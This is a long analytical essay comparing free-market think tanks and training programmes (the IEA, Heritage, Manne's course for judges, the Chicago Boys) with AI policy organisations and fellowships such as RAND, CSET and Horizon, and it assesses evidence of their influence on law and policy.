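Fisher recalled that Hayek advised him in 1946 or 1947 (accounts differ) to join with others in forming a scholarly research organisation. It would supply universities, schools, journalists and broadcasters with studies of markets and their practical uses (recollection reprinted in Petley 2021, *'Well grubbed, old mole!'*). Fisher took about eight years to do it. In 1956 he recruited Ralph Harris, a former economics lecturer who was writing editorials for a Glasgow newspaper, by promising a £1,000 budget and £10 a week for part-time work. Arthur Seldon, an economist who had been a socialist until he heard Hayek lecture, soon joined them.

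Fisher wanted to reach the general public, as an American foundation he admired was trying to do. Harris thought the Americans' pamphlets were not scholarly enough for Britain. According to Blundell, Seldon settled the argument in 1957 by handing in a manuscript on pensions that specialists could respect and laymen could follow.

Money also shaped the format. In *A Conversation with Harris and Seldon* (2001), the two men explain that they could not afford a sales force, so they aimed their papers at journalists, whose reviews would carry each argument to many more readers. A paper ran to about ten thousand words, with footnotes and a reading list, and a good sixth-former had to be able to understand it. At first they found so few suitable authors that they wrote three of the main works themselves. Later they hired young university economists for 100 guineas (£105) and no expenses. Authors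 began to queue to write for them, because a paper that got noticed could help a career.

Seldon found authors and edited their papers, while Harris raised money and spoke in public. They worked in adjoining rooms for thirty years. Seldon also wrote a preface to each paper that tied its subject to the general case for markets, so a student who picked up a pamphlet on rents also read the broader argument.

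The IEA took that doctrine from Adam Smith and Hayek: governments can't collect the knowledge they would need to direct an economy, and buyers and sellers reveal it through prices. Seldon (2005), in *The IEA, the LSE, and the Influence of Ideas*, says the institute's papers "refined and applied old truths to new subjects in contemporary circumstances". The subjects included telephones, town planning, aircraft and blood donation. Seldon's description is slightly too modest, because the institute also gathered some evidence. From 1964 it ran surveys that asked people about paying fees for schools and health care as well as higher taxes. Seldon reports that many who had seemed content with higher taxes preferred fees when asked about both. But he had chosen the question because theory already made him doubt that people were content with higher taxes.

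Seldon's firmest rule was that authors should not drop a recommendation because it was politically unrealistic. His young authors tended to recommend measures A, B and C and leave out D, E and F, because no government would adopt them. He told them that he was hiring scholars, not forecasters, and wanted to know where their reasoning led. Hutt's *Politically Impossible*, which the IEA first published in 1971, proposed that economists first give the best advice that economics can offer, and then a second-best version that allows for political judgement. A reader who has both can see what the compromise gives up.

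The rule could irritate even friendly politicians. Thatcher came to lunch at the IEA every year, and on one visit in the mid-1980s Harris and a group of professors pressed her to reform the welfare state. She said she had not expected to be so disheartened, and that she did not want to lose the next election.

The IEA also said it was independent of donors and parties. It refused government money, sought many small gifts rather than a few large ones, and told companies, "We shan't say what you want." Seldon once calculated that a fifth of his authors had left-of-centre sympathies. Harris had stood for Parliament as a Conservative ally, but when Thatcher made him a lord he sat as an independent.

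The institute was less candid about its purpose at the start. Petley quotes a 1956 letter in which Fisher's partner, Oliver Smedley, said he had drafted its aims in "rather cagey terms". Smedley feared that if they admitted to teaching free-market economics, opponents would question whether the institute deserved to be a charity. Seldon's later prefaces declared the institute's approach openly.

### A paper that became a law

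The IEA rarely changed a law directly. Its clearest success was its first Hobart Paper, written by Basil Yamey of the London School of Economics and published in February 1960. Yamey attacked resale price maintenance, the practice where a manufacturer sets the price every shop must charge. He estimated that ending it would make the affected goods about 5 per cent cheaper and save shoppers £180 million a year. Fisher thought the draft so dull that nobody would read it, but the paper went through four editions in five years.

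Edward Heath, then the minister for trade, took up the issue and got a law through Parliament in 1964 against angry opposition from small shopkeepers. Over lunch at the IEA, he pointed at Yamey and complained, "You are the cause of all my trouble!" The story comes from Blundell, who ran the institute and had every reason to repeat it. Still, the paper asked for the same thing as the law, four years earlier. Yamey had already made the case in a longer book in 1954, and the institute got him to make it briefly, with a figure that newspapers could print.

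Most papers had no such result. In 1968 two economists argued for paying blood donors. Seldon recalled that "hell broke loose", and Britain still relies on volunteers. By 1987 the IEA had published more than 300 titles, and Harris admitted that it had made no progress on health, education or social security.

### Copying the model

Seldon was surprised by how long it took anyone to imitate the IEA. Harris and Fisher toured Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Switzerland hoping to start similar institutes. They found sympathetic academics but nobody who would open an office and raise the money. Harris concluded that an institute needs a scholar, a businessman and finance, and that most countries could supply only one or two of the three. London may also have been an unusually good place for a think tank. The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock wrote that the United States would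 have to combine New York, Washington and several other cities to match it. People were still debating why no American IEA had emerged when Blundell, Davies and colleagues (2013) discussed Seldon's work.

According to Global Dialogue's *The Atlas Network* (2018), Fisher helped start the Fraser Institute in Canada, the Manhattan Institute in New York and the Centre for Independent Studies in Australia. The Atlas Network, which he founded in 1981, gives new think tanks start-up money, advice, training and introductions to donors. Djelic argues in *Spreading Ideas to Govern the World* that the organisation took on a second role as it grew, turning scattered institutes into a coordinated international community.

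The network grew quickly. Blundell counted 36 institutes in 18 countries in 1987 and more than 50 in at least 30 countries two years later. Global Dialogue counted some 475 in more than 90 countries by 2018. Grantable's *Atlas Economic Research Foundation*, an entry in a directory of charities, now lists nearly 600 partners in more than 100 countries. These figures include institutes that Atlas helped but did not start, and others that joined later, so they overstate how many think tanks exist because of Fisher.

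The sums are smaller than the counts suggest. Atlas had revenue of $28.8 million in 2023, according to Cause IQ, which compiles charities' tax filings. Atlas Network's *Financials* reports that it gave more than $11 million in grants in 2024 to organisations working in 94 countries, or roughly $120,000 per country. Not all the partners do what the IEA did. Some publish theory, some advise governments, and Global Dialogue accuses others of infiltrating opponents and spreading false news about them.

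### Writing for people who are about to vote

Edwin Feulner, a congressional aide, helped found the Heritage Foundation in 1973. He liked to tell how a respected think tank had delivered its study of a proposed supersonic airliner to Congress just after the Senate voted on it. Heritage would deliver its papers before votes and keep them short enough for a busy legislator to read. It helped its readers act on beliefs they already held, whereas the IEA wanted to change what educated people took for granted.

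The Centre for Policy Studies in London served a single party. Keith Joseph, a senior Conservative, visited the IEA in 1964 to learn what it was doing, then stayed away until 1974, when he came back after his party had lost office. That year he founded the Centre with Thatcher and the journalist Alfred Sherman to change the Conservatives' minds before they governed again. Global Dialogue credits the IEA with putting together Thatcher's election platform, but offers no evidence, and the Centre was much better placed to do it. Harris and Seldon claimed only that she had adopted some of what they had argued for.

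Each approach had a drawback. An IEA author could recommend anything but could not know whether or when a minister would listen. Heritage had policymakers who listened, so it had to propose things they could do within a session of Congress. The Centre's influence depended on the Conservatives winning.

In 1980 Heritage spent $100,000 and enlisted 250 contributors to write its best-known work, *Mandate for Leadership*, a set of some 2,000 recommendations for a conservative president. Feulner told Education Week (1981) that if Reagan had lost, the foundation would have had to absorb the cost. He described the work as "not a broad philosophical book" and said its writers knew how bills are put together. Education Week also reported that the writers included aides to Republican members of Congress.

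### How much of the Mandate did Reagan adopt?

People often cite the share of the Heritage Foundation's *Mandate for Leadership* that Reagan adopted as proof of what a think tank can do, but the figure varies by source. White's *Reagan Given Passing Grade By Conservative Think tank* (1981) described Heritage's own report card, which scored education separately. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heritage Foundation's ideas permeate Reagan administration* gave foundation officials' estimate for the whole book. The foundation has since published two more figures, one in *Reagan and Heritage* and one in *Share the Mandate for Leadership with those who need it most*, an appeal to supporters. Resilience gives a number without saying where it comes from.

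| Source of the count | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White, on education only | The administration took action | 17 of 29, or 58 per cent |
| The Christian Science Monitor | "Completed or begun" after a year | More than 60 per cent |
| Heritage, *Reagan and Heritage* | "Adopted or attempted" | Nearly two-thirds |
| Heritage, appeal to supporters | Implemented in the first year | Nearly half |
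| Resilience | Adopted | 775, or about 39 per cent |

Much of the variation comes from whether a score counts proposals that were attempted or considered but not adopted. The report card listed efforts to abolish the Department of Education among the year's "tremendous" changes, but Congress kept the department throughout Reagan's presidency. Heritage used a similarly generous definition for Donald Trump's first year, when it included proposals still "under consideration" in the 64 per cent it credited to him (quoted in The Patriot Post, 2018).

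Even an honest count would give revoking a rule on school dress codes the same weight as cutting billions from the budget. The larger problem is that Republicans wrote the Mandate for other Republicans, so the administration would have done some of these things without it. To show influence, a historian would need evidence that officials took proposals from the book that nobody else was making, and the counts don't provide it. The Mandate probably saved the new administration months of work by turning its wishes into instructions for each department.

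### The AI organisations

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded in 2019, resembles the IEA in writing short, readable papers with academic standing. Unlike Seldon, it relies mainly on its own staff, who often start from data. For *Silicon Twist* (2022), CSET researchers went through thousands of the Chinese military's purchasing records and found that American companies had designed most of the computer chips the military ordered. Four months later, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The timing suggests the paper may have influenced the decision, but Washington had been tightening controls on chips for several years and had plenty of other sources of information.

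The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford and became independent in 2021. *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked there, proposed that governments do three things: set safety standards for the most capable models, require companies to register and report so that regulators can see what they are building, and find ways to enforce the standards. The laws in California and New York mostly enact the reporting. Some of the paper's co-authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which gave it inside knowledge but would have been hard for Seldon to reconcile with his idea of independence.

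RAND, a large American research organisation, started in the 1940s with studies for the air force and still does much of its work for government departments. AI is only one of RAND's many programmes, so its staff can bring officials ideas about AI through relationships they built while working on other subjects, which a young organisation can't do.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is much smaller and concentrates on the most advanced AI. Its work can be narrow and technical. For example, American officials want to know whether exported chips have been smuggled on to another country. In 2024 Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of IAPS suggested that a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within a millisecond, the chip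 can't be more than 150 kilometres from the server. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on exported chips.

Other groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, concentrate on legislation, as Heritage did. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020 to oppose a Californian plan to replace cash bail with computerised risk scores, and the group later turned to advanced AI. The Secure AI Project works mainly on state laws. In California an outside group can be a bill's official sponsor, which means it helps write the text, finds supporters and sends witnesses to hearings.

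None of these organisations belongs to a party, whereas the Centre for Policy Studies in effect did. This independence limits their access to any one government, but it may protect them when governments change.

### Two proposals that reached a rule

The clearest case of RAND's influence on AI policy is Biden's executive order. In the spring of 2023 RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told senators that the government should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs, computing clusters and trained models. The order Biden signed that October used the act to require reports on all three. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had also helped draft the order.

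This is better evidence of influence than any count of the Mandate's adopted proposals. Matheny made the proposal in public, months before the order, and his choice of a Korean War statute was unusual enough to recognise in the order. Other people were also suggesting that companies should report large training runs, so the idea wasn't RAND's alone. RAND probably contributed by identifying a power that the president could already use without Congress.

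The Secure AI Project and Encode achieved a more lasting result with SB 53, which both officially sponsored. Their sponsorship shows that they worked on the bill but not which clauses they wrote, and Senator Wiener's office would not say who had asked for which change. Yamey's influence is easier to trace because he was a single author making a single demand, and a minister complained to him about it.

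The Californian campaign also looks a little like Hutt's procedure in reverse. Encode and its allies first proposed a strong bill, and a weaker one passed a year later. But Hutt wanted economists to publish the strong and weak versions side by side and label them, so everyone could see the difference. In California, a veto and closed negotiations produced the weaker version. A reader who sees only SB 53 cannot tell which omissions its sponsors thought wise and which they accepted as a compromise.

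### Where the likeness fails

Seldon could commission a paper on almost any industry and know roughly what it would recommend. AI policy has no theory from which recommendations follow so predictably. Most people in the field agree that companies should test dangerous models, but a regulator cannot work out from that principle which tests to require or what result should stop a release. Those questions need research, and the answers keep changing as the models improve.

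RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) shows what such work involves. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal them and described five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that might stop the most capable states. Lawmakers who want companies to protect their models can now ask for a specific level of security instead of "adequate" security.

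Research of this kind can also produce unwelcome results. In a RAND study published in January 2024, teams played attackers planning to use a biological weapon, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. The chatbots then available made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were. This weakened one of the most common arguments for regulating AI at the time, though it could not show what later models would do. The IEA had little reason to test its central claims this way because it regarded them as established.

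All this makes Hutt's advice harder to follow. An economist who believed in free trade knew what undiluted advice on tariffs would be, but an AI researcher often can't say what the ideal safety standard is, even with politics set aside. Some weak proposals in AI therefore honestly reflect what researchers don't know.

Governments also have their own experts on AI, partly because the AI safety field argued for official testing bodies and some of its members went to work in them. The IEA, by contrast, often made its name by contradicting official experts. In 1965, by Harris's account, it published a paper by John Brunner predicting that the Labour government's National Plan for the economy would fail, before the plan came out. The plan collapsed within nine months, and a minister quoted the paper.

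The United States announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain. A year later nine countries and the European Union formed a network of such bodies. Governments copied the British model across continents far faster than Fisher copied the IEA. Companies often let these institutes examine a model before its release, while most independent groups see only what companies publish or sell.

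But an official institute answers to its government. In 2025 the American and British governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Staff at such institutes can publish test results, but they can't campaign for a law that their government opposes. Encode and the Secure AI Project can campaign for such a law, though they usually have to rely on other people's tests.

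## Does training officials and placing staff change decisions?

Encode and the Secure AI Project try to persuade legislators from outside government. Free-market economists also taught serving officials and trained students who later took office. The AI safety field has mostly paid for experts to work in officials' offices. Researchers have studied only one of these methods, teaching officials, well enough to estimate its effect on decisions.

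### Posts and students paid for by the Volker Fund

The Volker Fund paid Hayek's salary at Chicago and helped to pay Mises, whose salary as a visiting professor at New York University from 1945 to 1969 came from outside donors. It also paid Murray Rothbard, a younger member of Mises's seminar, while he wrote *Man, Economy, and State* (1962), and employed him to report on which scholars and manuscripts deserved its help.

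The fund's money also brought Aaron Director to Chicago's law school in 1946. He taught an antitrust course there with Edward Levi. According to their students, Levi spent four days a week explaining the judges' reasoning, and on the fifth Director used economics to argue that it made no sense. Henry Manne and Robert Bork, later a leading critic of American antitrust law, both studied at the school in those years. In 1976, Manne began teaching economics to judges.

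The judges who took Manne's course published rulings over decades, so we can compare their decisions from before and after it. We can't know what Manne himself would have believed without Director's influence.

### A course for federal judges

Manne, then a law professor in Miami, opened the Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976. The course lasted three weeks at first and never less than two. Classes could run from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., six days a week, and covered prices, property rights, contracts, regulation and some statistics. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. The lecturers included Friedman and Paul Samuelson, the best-known American Keynesian. Judges appointed by presidents of both parties attended, and by 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had taken the course.

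Manne invited every federal judge to apply and admitted them in the order they applied. Companies that often appeared in federal courts helped pay for the course, and he did not want to be accused of recruiting judges a donor had in mind. This later helped researchers, because if he had picked the judges most open to his views, their rulings would have reflected his selection as much as his teaching. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so judges who applied late had to wait for another session.

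*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2026), an article in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, estimated the course's effect on the judges' rulings. The October 2024 manuscript (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2024) gives the methods and estimates in detail. The economists used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each judge's rulings after the course with the change over the same years among judges on the same court who attended at a different time.

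Suppose two judges sit on the same court and hear similar cases. Judge A takes the course in 1980 and Judge B takes it in 1985.

| Share of votes against regulators | 1977–79 | 1981–83 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 40% | 58% | +18 points |
| Judge B | 50% | 54% | +4 points |
| Estimated effect of the course | | | 14 points |

Judge B had not yet taken the course, so something else caused the 4-point rise, perhaps a new statute or a run of weak cases from the agencies. Judge A faced the same conditions, so the method subtracts those 4 points from Judge A's 18.

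The subtraction is correct only if Judge A would also have risen by 4 points without the course, an assumption economists call parallel trends. The assumption fails if Judge A was already turning against regulators and applied for that reason. First-come admission makes this less likely, because the waiting list partly determined when a judge got in, but judges still chose when to apply.

Ash and his co-authors also used judges who had already attended as comparisons. This works only if the effect of the course does not keep growing over time. If Judge B had attended in 1976 and the course were still moving his votes, the method would subtract too much from the change in Judge A's votes and understate the course's effect.

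The study left out judges who never attended the course, because they already differed from the attenders beforehand. It relied on appeals courts' near-random assignment of cases within a court and year to make each judge's cases comparable.

### What changed after the course

The data include about 200,000 published decisions of the federal appeals courts from 1970 to 2005, and about a million criminal sentences from the trial courts. In the manuscript's introduction the sentences run from 1992 to 2011, but in its data section and results chart they stop at 2003.

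The economists measured economic language with a computer model that places words near each other if they appear in similar contexts. They calculated how close each appeals opinion came to a short list of terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". For votes, they counted how often judges ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency and federal labour agencies, which economists who wrote about law often criticised. For sentencing, they looked mainly at whether a convicted defendant went to prison.

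| Outcome | Estimated change after the course | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in opinions | Up 0.36 standard deviations within six years; up 0.47 in the period before 1987 | Close to zero over all years; not significant if judges who never attended are included |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Votes were already moving this way in the three years before attendance |
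| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up 6 points, or 8 for non-drug crimes | A trend from before the course may explain part of it |
| Length of sentence | About 20 per cent longer | Changes with the statistical model |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up 30 points within six years; up 5 over all years | Experts had coded only a 5 per cent sample of cases |

The effect on votes against regulators is the most important result for policy, but the baseline rate is unclear. An appendix lists the average of this measure as 0.87. If 87 per cent of votes went against the agencies, there was little room for a rise of 16 points. The label may be reversed, in which case about 13 per cent of votes went against the agencies and the course more than doubled that rate.

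The shift in the judges' votes before the course is more troubling, because it could mean that judges who were already turning against regulators signed up for it. Ash and his co-authors report that this earlier shift disappears when they allow each judge a separate trend, or account for how many colleagues had attended, while the rise after the course remains. But they concede that they cannot rule out self-selection. The results for both votes and language also depend on giving every judge equal weight in each year, and neither holds when courts and years with more cases count for more.

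In 1993 Judge Grady Jolly, who had taken Manne's course, rejected the agency's plan to make polluters pay for a new water supply after chemicals had contaminated groundwater in Texas. He called the plan "arbitrary and capricious", and other courts have cited the case more than 200 times. The decision fits what Manne's lecturers taught, but judges who had never met Manne also ruled against the agency, so this case alone cannot show the effect of the course.

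### Claims that did not survive

The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative* described a 2018 draft of the study, years before a journal published it. The draft attributed 28 to 42 per cent of the rise in judicial conservatism to the course. The 2024 manuscript attributes 10 per cent. The economists multiplied their smallest estimate, a rise of 5 points in conservative votes, by the 40 per cent of appeals judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a total rise of 20. The margin of error on the 5-point estimate includes zero.

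The 2018 draft also reported that judges who had never attended picked up economic language from colleagues who had, but the later manuscript found little evidence of this. The draft also reported that trained judges gave 20 per cent longer sentences after 2005, when the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion, and that their sentences differed more by race. Neither sentencing finding appears in the main text of the later manuscript, which uses sentencing data that end before 2005.

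Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) wrote in the abstract of a later draft that trained judges favoured laxer enforcement of antitrust law and issued more conservative decisions in economic cases. Neither claim appears in the journal abstract. The manuscript's antitrust test uses only about 100 cases from the years around the course, and most of its estimates are indistinguishable from zero. The lack of a clear effect is striking because antitrust was one of Manne's main interests and part of his pitch to corporate donors.

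The 2018 draft put the rise in votes against the agencies at about 5 points, a third of the later figure. Because the estimate changed so much between drafts, we can be more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

### What the judges learned

Manne presented the course as neutral, and critics called it propaganda. The lecturers included liberal economists, but George Priest, a Yale law professor who taught there, recalled that Manne kept them to topics where they could do little harm. Henry Butler, a former director, remembered Samuelson usually talking about personal investment. Orley Ashenfelter, another economist, explained how to predict the price of wine from the weather and then held a tasting. Armen Alchian, who shared Manne's outlook, told the judges that he would refuse to crush a magic capsule that would clean the air over Los Angeles, because poor tenants would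 then pay higher rents.

The lecturers had this effect while teaching what Ash and his co-authors describe as mainstream economics, though the approach belonged to the 1970s and a modern course would differ. Judge Robert Carter, who considered himself a social progressive, thought the economists' views on race and social policy were "Neanderthal". He still said the course had taught him that "social good comes at a price" and that he now weighed the cost.

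The prison results are a weaker test of the teaching. Criminal law was not a focus of the course, and economic reasoning can justify harsher sentences, which deter crime, or fewer prison terms, which save money and keep people at work. However, the rise was smaller, and not statistically significant, for drug crimes. This fits the lectures, which Friedman always opened by arguing for legalising recreational drugs.

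Ash and his co-authors argue that economics was especially persuasive because it gave judges one general way of thinking about every subject they rule on. The study cannot show this, because it had no course in another subject for comparison. The course's organisers also sent judges further reading and invited them to more events. Among judges appointed by Republicans, those who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Trained trial judges also seem to have won more promotions from Republican presidents. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the people the judges associated with after the course.

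### The Chicago Boys

Unlike the judges who took Manne's course, who already had power, the Chilean economists trained at Chicago waited almost twenty years for it. In 1956 the University of Chicago and the Catholic University of Chile signed an agreement, funded by the US foreign-aid agency, to train Chilean economists and rebuild economics teaching in Santiago. The Americans wanted a counterweight to the economists there who favoured high tariffs and state-led industry. The Chicago professor Arnold Harberger mentored the students. By one count, about a hundred Chileans studied at Chicago between 1957 and 1970. Sergio de Castro, one of the first, came home to teach and later became dean of the Catholic University's economics faculty.

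Chilean politicians mostly ignored these "Chicago Boys". Some of them drafted proposals for Jorge Alessandri, the conservative candidate for president in 1970, but his circle found them too drastic, and he lost to Salvador Allende. In 1972 and 1973 de Castro and his colleagues wrote a plan for whatever government came next. It was so thick that people called it *El Ladrillo*, "the brick". A retired naval officer passed it to the navy's leaders. The armed forces seized power on 11 September 1973, and the officers who took charge of the economy had copies almost at once.

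The generals did not adopt the whole plan immediately. Inflation was still several hundred per cent in 1974. In March 1975 Friedman visited Chile, met General Augusto Pinochet for about 45 minutes and recommended "shock treatment", a sudden cut in government spending and money creation. The next month Pinochet gave the economists control of policy. They cut spending by about a quarter, freed most prices and sold hundreds of companies. They lowered tariffs from an average of more than 90 per cent in 1973 to a nearly uniform 10 per cent in 1979. Output fell by about 13 per cent in 1975, then grew quickly. Inflation fell below 10 per cent in 1981.

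In 1979 de Castro, by then finance minister, fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar to hold inflation down. Friedman had argued against fixed rates for most countries, though he accepted that a small country might tie its currency to a larger one. Chilean law raised wages in line with past inflation, so costs kept rising while the exchange rate stayed fixed. Foreign loans poured in, and banks lent heavily to companies that their own owners controlled. When foreign lending dried up, de Castro waited for wages and prices to fall. In 1953 Friedman had compared this kind of adjustment to persuading everybody to get up an hour earlier instead of changing the clocks. Output fell by about 14 per cent in 1982, and about a fifth of the workforce was unemployed. Pinochet replaced de Castro that April, the government devalued in June, and in January 1983 it took over the largest private banks.

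Hernán Büchi, finance minister from 1985, had studied at Columbia, not Chicago. He kept the economy open, but the government supervised banks more strictly and managed the exchange rate flexibly. The economy was growing rapidly by the end of the decade. The elected governments after 1990 kept tariffs low, raised taxes and spent more on the poor. The official poverty rate fell from about 45 per cent in 1987 to about 20 per cent in 2000. Inequality stayed high, and anger over pensions and the cost of living contributed to mass protests in 2019. Supporters credit the later growth to the original reforms, while critics credit it to the corrections. One country's history is not enough to settle the question.

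The training clearly influenced what the government did. The people who carried out the plan had written it before the coup. Military rule alone would not have produced the same policies, since the generals who took power in Brazil in 1964 expanded state companies. But the training did not win voters over, and the plan became policy only because soldiers had abolished elections.

The association with Pinochet's regime in Chile did lasting damage to the neoliberal movement's reputation. The regime killed more than 3,000 people and tortured tens of thousands. In August 1976 Orlando Letelier, a former minister under Allende, argued in The Nation that the regime could not have carried out its economic programme without the repression. Pinochet's agents killed him with a car bomb in Washington the next month. Friedman won his Nobel prize that autumn, and protesters demonstrated against him in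 Stockholm. He said he had given the generals technical advice without endorsing them, and he had turned down honorary degrees from Chilean universities. Hayek was less careful, telling the Chilean newspaper *El Mercurio* in 1981 that he preferred a liberal dictator to a democratic government without liberalism.

Friedman spent six days in Chile, and critics brought it up for the rest of his life. Teachers can't choose which government their students will serve, but the public may still hold them responsible.

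### AI fellows in Washington

The closest counterpart in AI to Manne's course may be the short training that Stanford University has offered congressional staff since 2022. AI safety funders have put more effort into fellowships, whose fellows work inside an office for a year or two and help somebody else decide. Fellowships are unlike both Manne's course and the Chilean programme.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known fellowship programme. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained its origins in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). While recruiting for CSET in 2019, he met engineers and scientists who understood AI but had no policy experience, so hiring them seemed risky. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, incubated the fellowship and gave nearly $3 million for the class of 2022. Horizon then became a separate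 charity.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 class. Fellows train part-time and online from January to March, learning how the government works and how to write a memo. In April and May they talk to offices, and fellows and offices choose each other. Horizon then pays the fellow's salary, and the host office directs the work. Fellows receive $130,000 a year, recent graduates $78,000, and senior fellows, a new grade, at least $190,000. A 1970 law allows non-profit organisations like Horizon to pay people who work inside federal agencies and Congress.

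According to a recruitment advert from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, more than 80 fellows had taken full-time placements since 2022, and another 35, its largest class, were joining in 2026. In its call for 2027, Horizon says it finds hosts for nearly all its fellows and that over 90 per cent of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government.

TechCongress is older and narrower. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, started it, and its first two fellows began work in 2016. It places engineers and other technologists in congressional offices, usually for about a year, to work on subjects such as AI, privacy and cybersecurity. The two programmes are not fully independent. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $240,000 in grants from Horizon to the TechCongress Foundation.

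Congress does lack this expertise. As late as October 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) found that apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first. Offices without such a person depend more on fellows and lobbyists.

### The Politico investigation and the replies

On 13 October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led majority leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other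 fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the network would draw lawmakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because fellows were working on laws that could affect their backers. Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Open Philanthropy, had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, whose study of early field growth covered the neoliberals, sat on Anthropic's board for a time.

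Zwetsloot replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that neither it nor its grantees were acting for money. Moskovitz said any profit from Anthropic would go to charity. But Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said they need not hold any particular worldview. Horizon had dropped the wording about shared interests by the time of the investigation.

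Politico took many of the placements from Horizon's own website, so Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, went too far in calling the influence covert. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made the fairer complaint that paying fellows through Horizon hid where the money came from.

Politico identified who had access but did not show that a fellow had changed a bill. Blumenthal's spokesman would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing. Young's fellow had little to do with AI, and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about chips and research. The roadmap for AI policy that Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published in May 2024 suggests the fellows had limited influence. Its main proposal was at least $32 billion a year for research, and it did not call for licences.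 Advocates of stricter rules complained that it contained little regulation.

Attention later shifted to chip exports. The Washington Examiner, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon's profiles of two fellows mentioned work on export controls, which many effective altruists support as a way to keep advanced chips from China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The Senate put the measure in its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law.

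Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum, and that hosts decide what fellows do. A person close to the institute told the newspaper that some fellows doubt the case for export controls, and some have published essays against apocalyptic predictions about AI. The tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* partly support the claim about donors. They show about $30 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Most of the rest came through charities that pass on other people's donations, so the filings do not identify the original donors.

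These ties may hurt Horizon more now than they did in 2023. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Horizon fellows who join federal agencies now work for that administration.

### What no study has measured

No study has measured whether AI fellows change the content of bills, the questions members ask in hearings, or the rules agencies write. Founders Pledge's evaluation for donors, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, relied on interviews and found it too early to judge confidently even how the programme affected fellows' careers.

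Horizon's figure of 90 per cent also doesn't show an effect on careers, because people who apply for such fellowships already want to work in policy, and many would have found a way without one. Researchers at Harvard addressed this problem for other programmes by comparing fellows with finalists who did not get a place. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* covers more than 2,000 applicants to four American programmes. A year after the programmes ended, the share of fellows working in government was 30 percentage points higher than that of finalists. The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) finds that the gap shrinks over time but lasts at least eight years. Selection panels may have picked the more committed finalists, which would inflate the gap. Still, this is good evidence that fellowships can bring people into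 government, though not that policy changes once they arrive.

Researchers could use the same idea to study decisions, but they would need to compare offices as well as people. Horizon's matching makes that hard because a senator who already plans an AI bill is more likely to ask for an AI fellow. Researchers who relied on a simple count would credit the fellow with the senator's plans. The best remedy would be a lottery. If more offices wanted fellows than Horizon could supply, it could draw lots among those that a fellow was willing to join. Without a lottery, researchers could compare decisions before and after 2027 in offices that host a fellow that year and in similar offices that host one in 2029, much as Ash and his co-authors compared judges.

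The researchers would announce their measures beforehand. They could collect every question about AI that members ask in hearings, the AI bills they introduce and the witnesses they invite. Coders who did not know which offices had fellows would sort each item by subject, such as catastrophic misuse, loss of control, discrimination, jobs or competition with China. The researchers would also check bills on unrelated subjects, such as farming, which an AI fellow should not affect.

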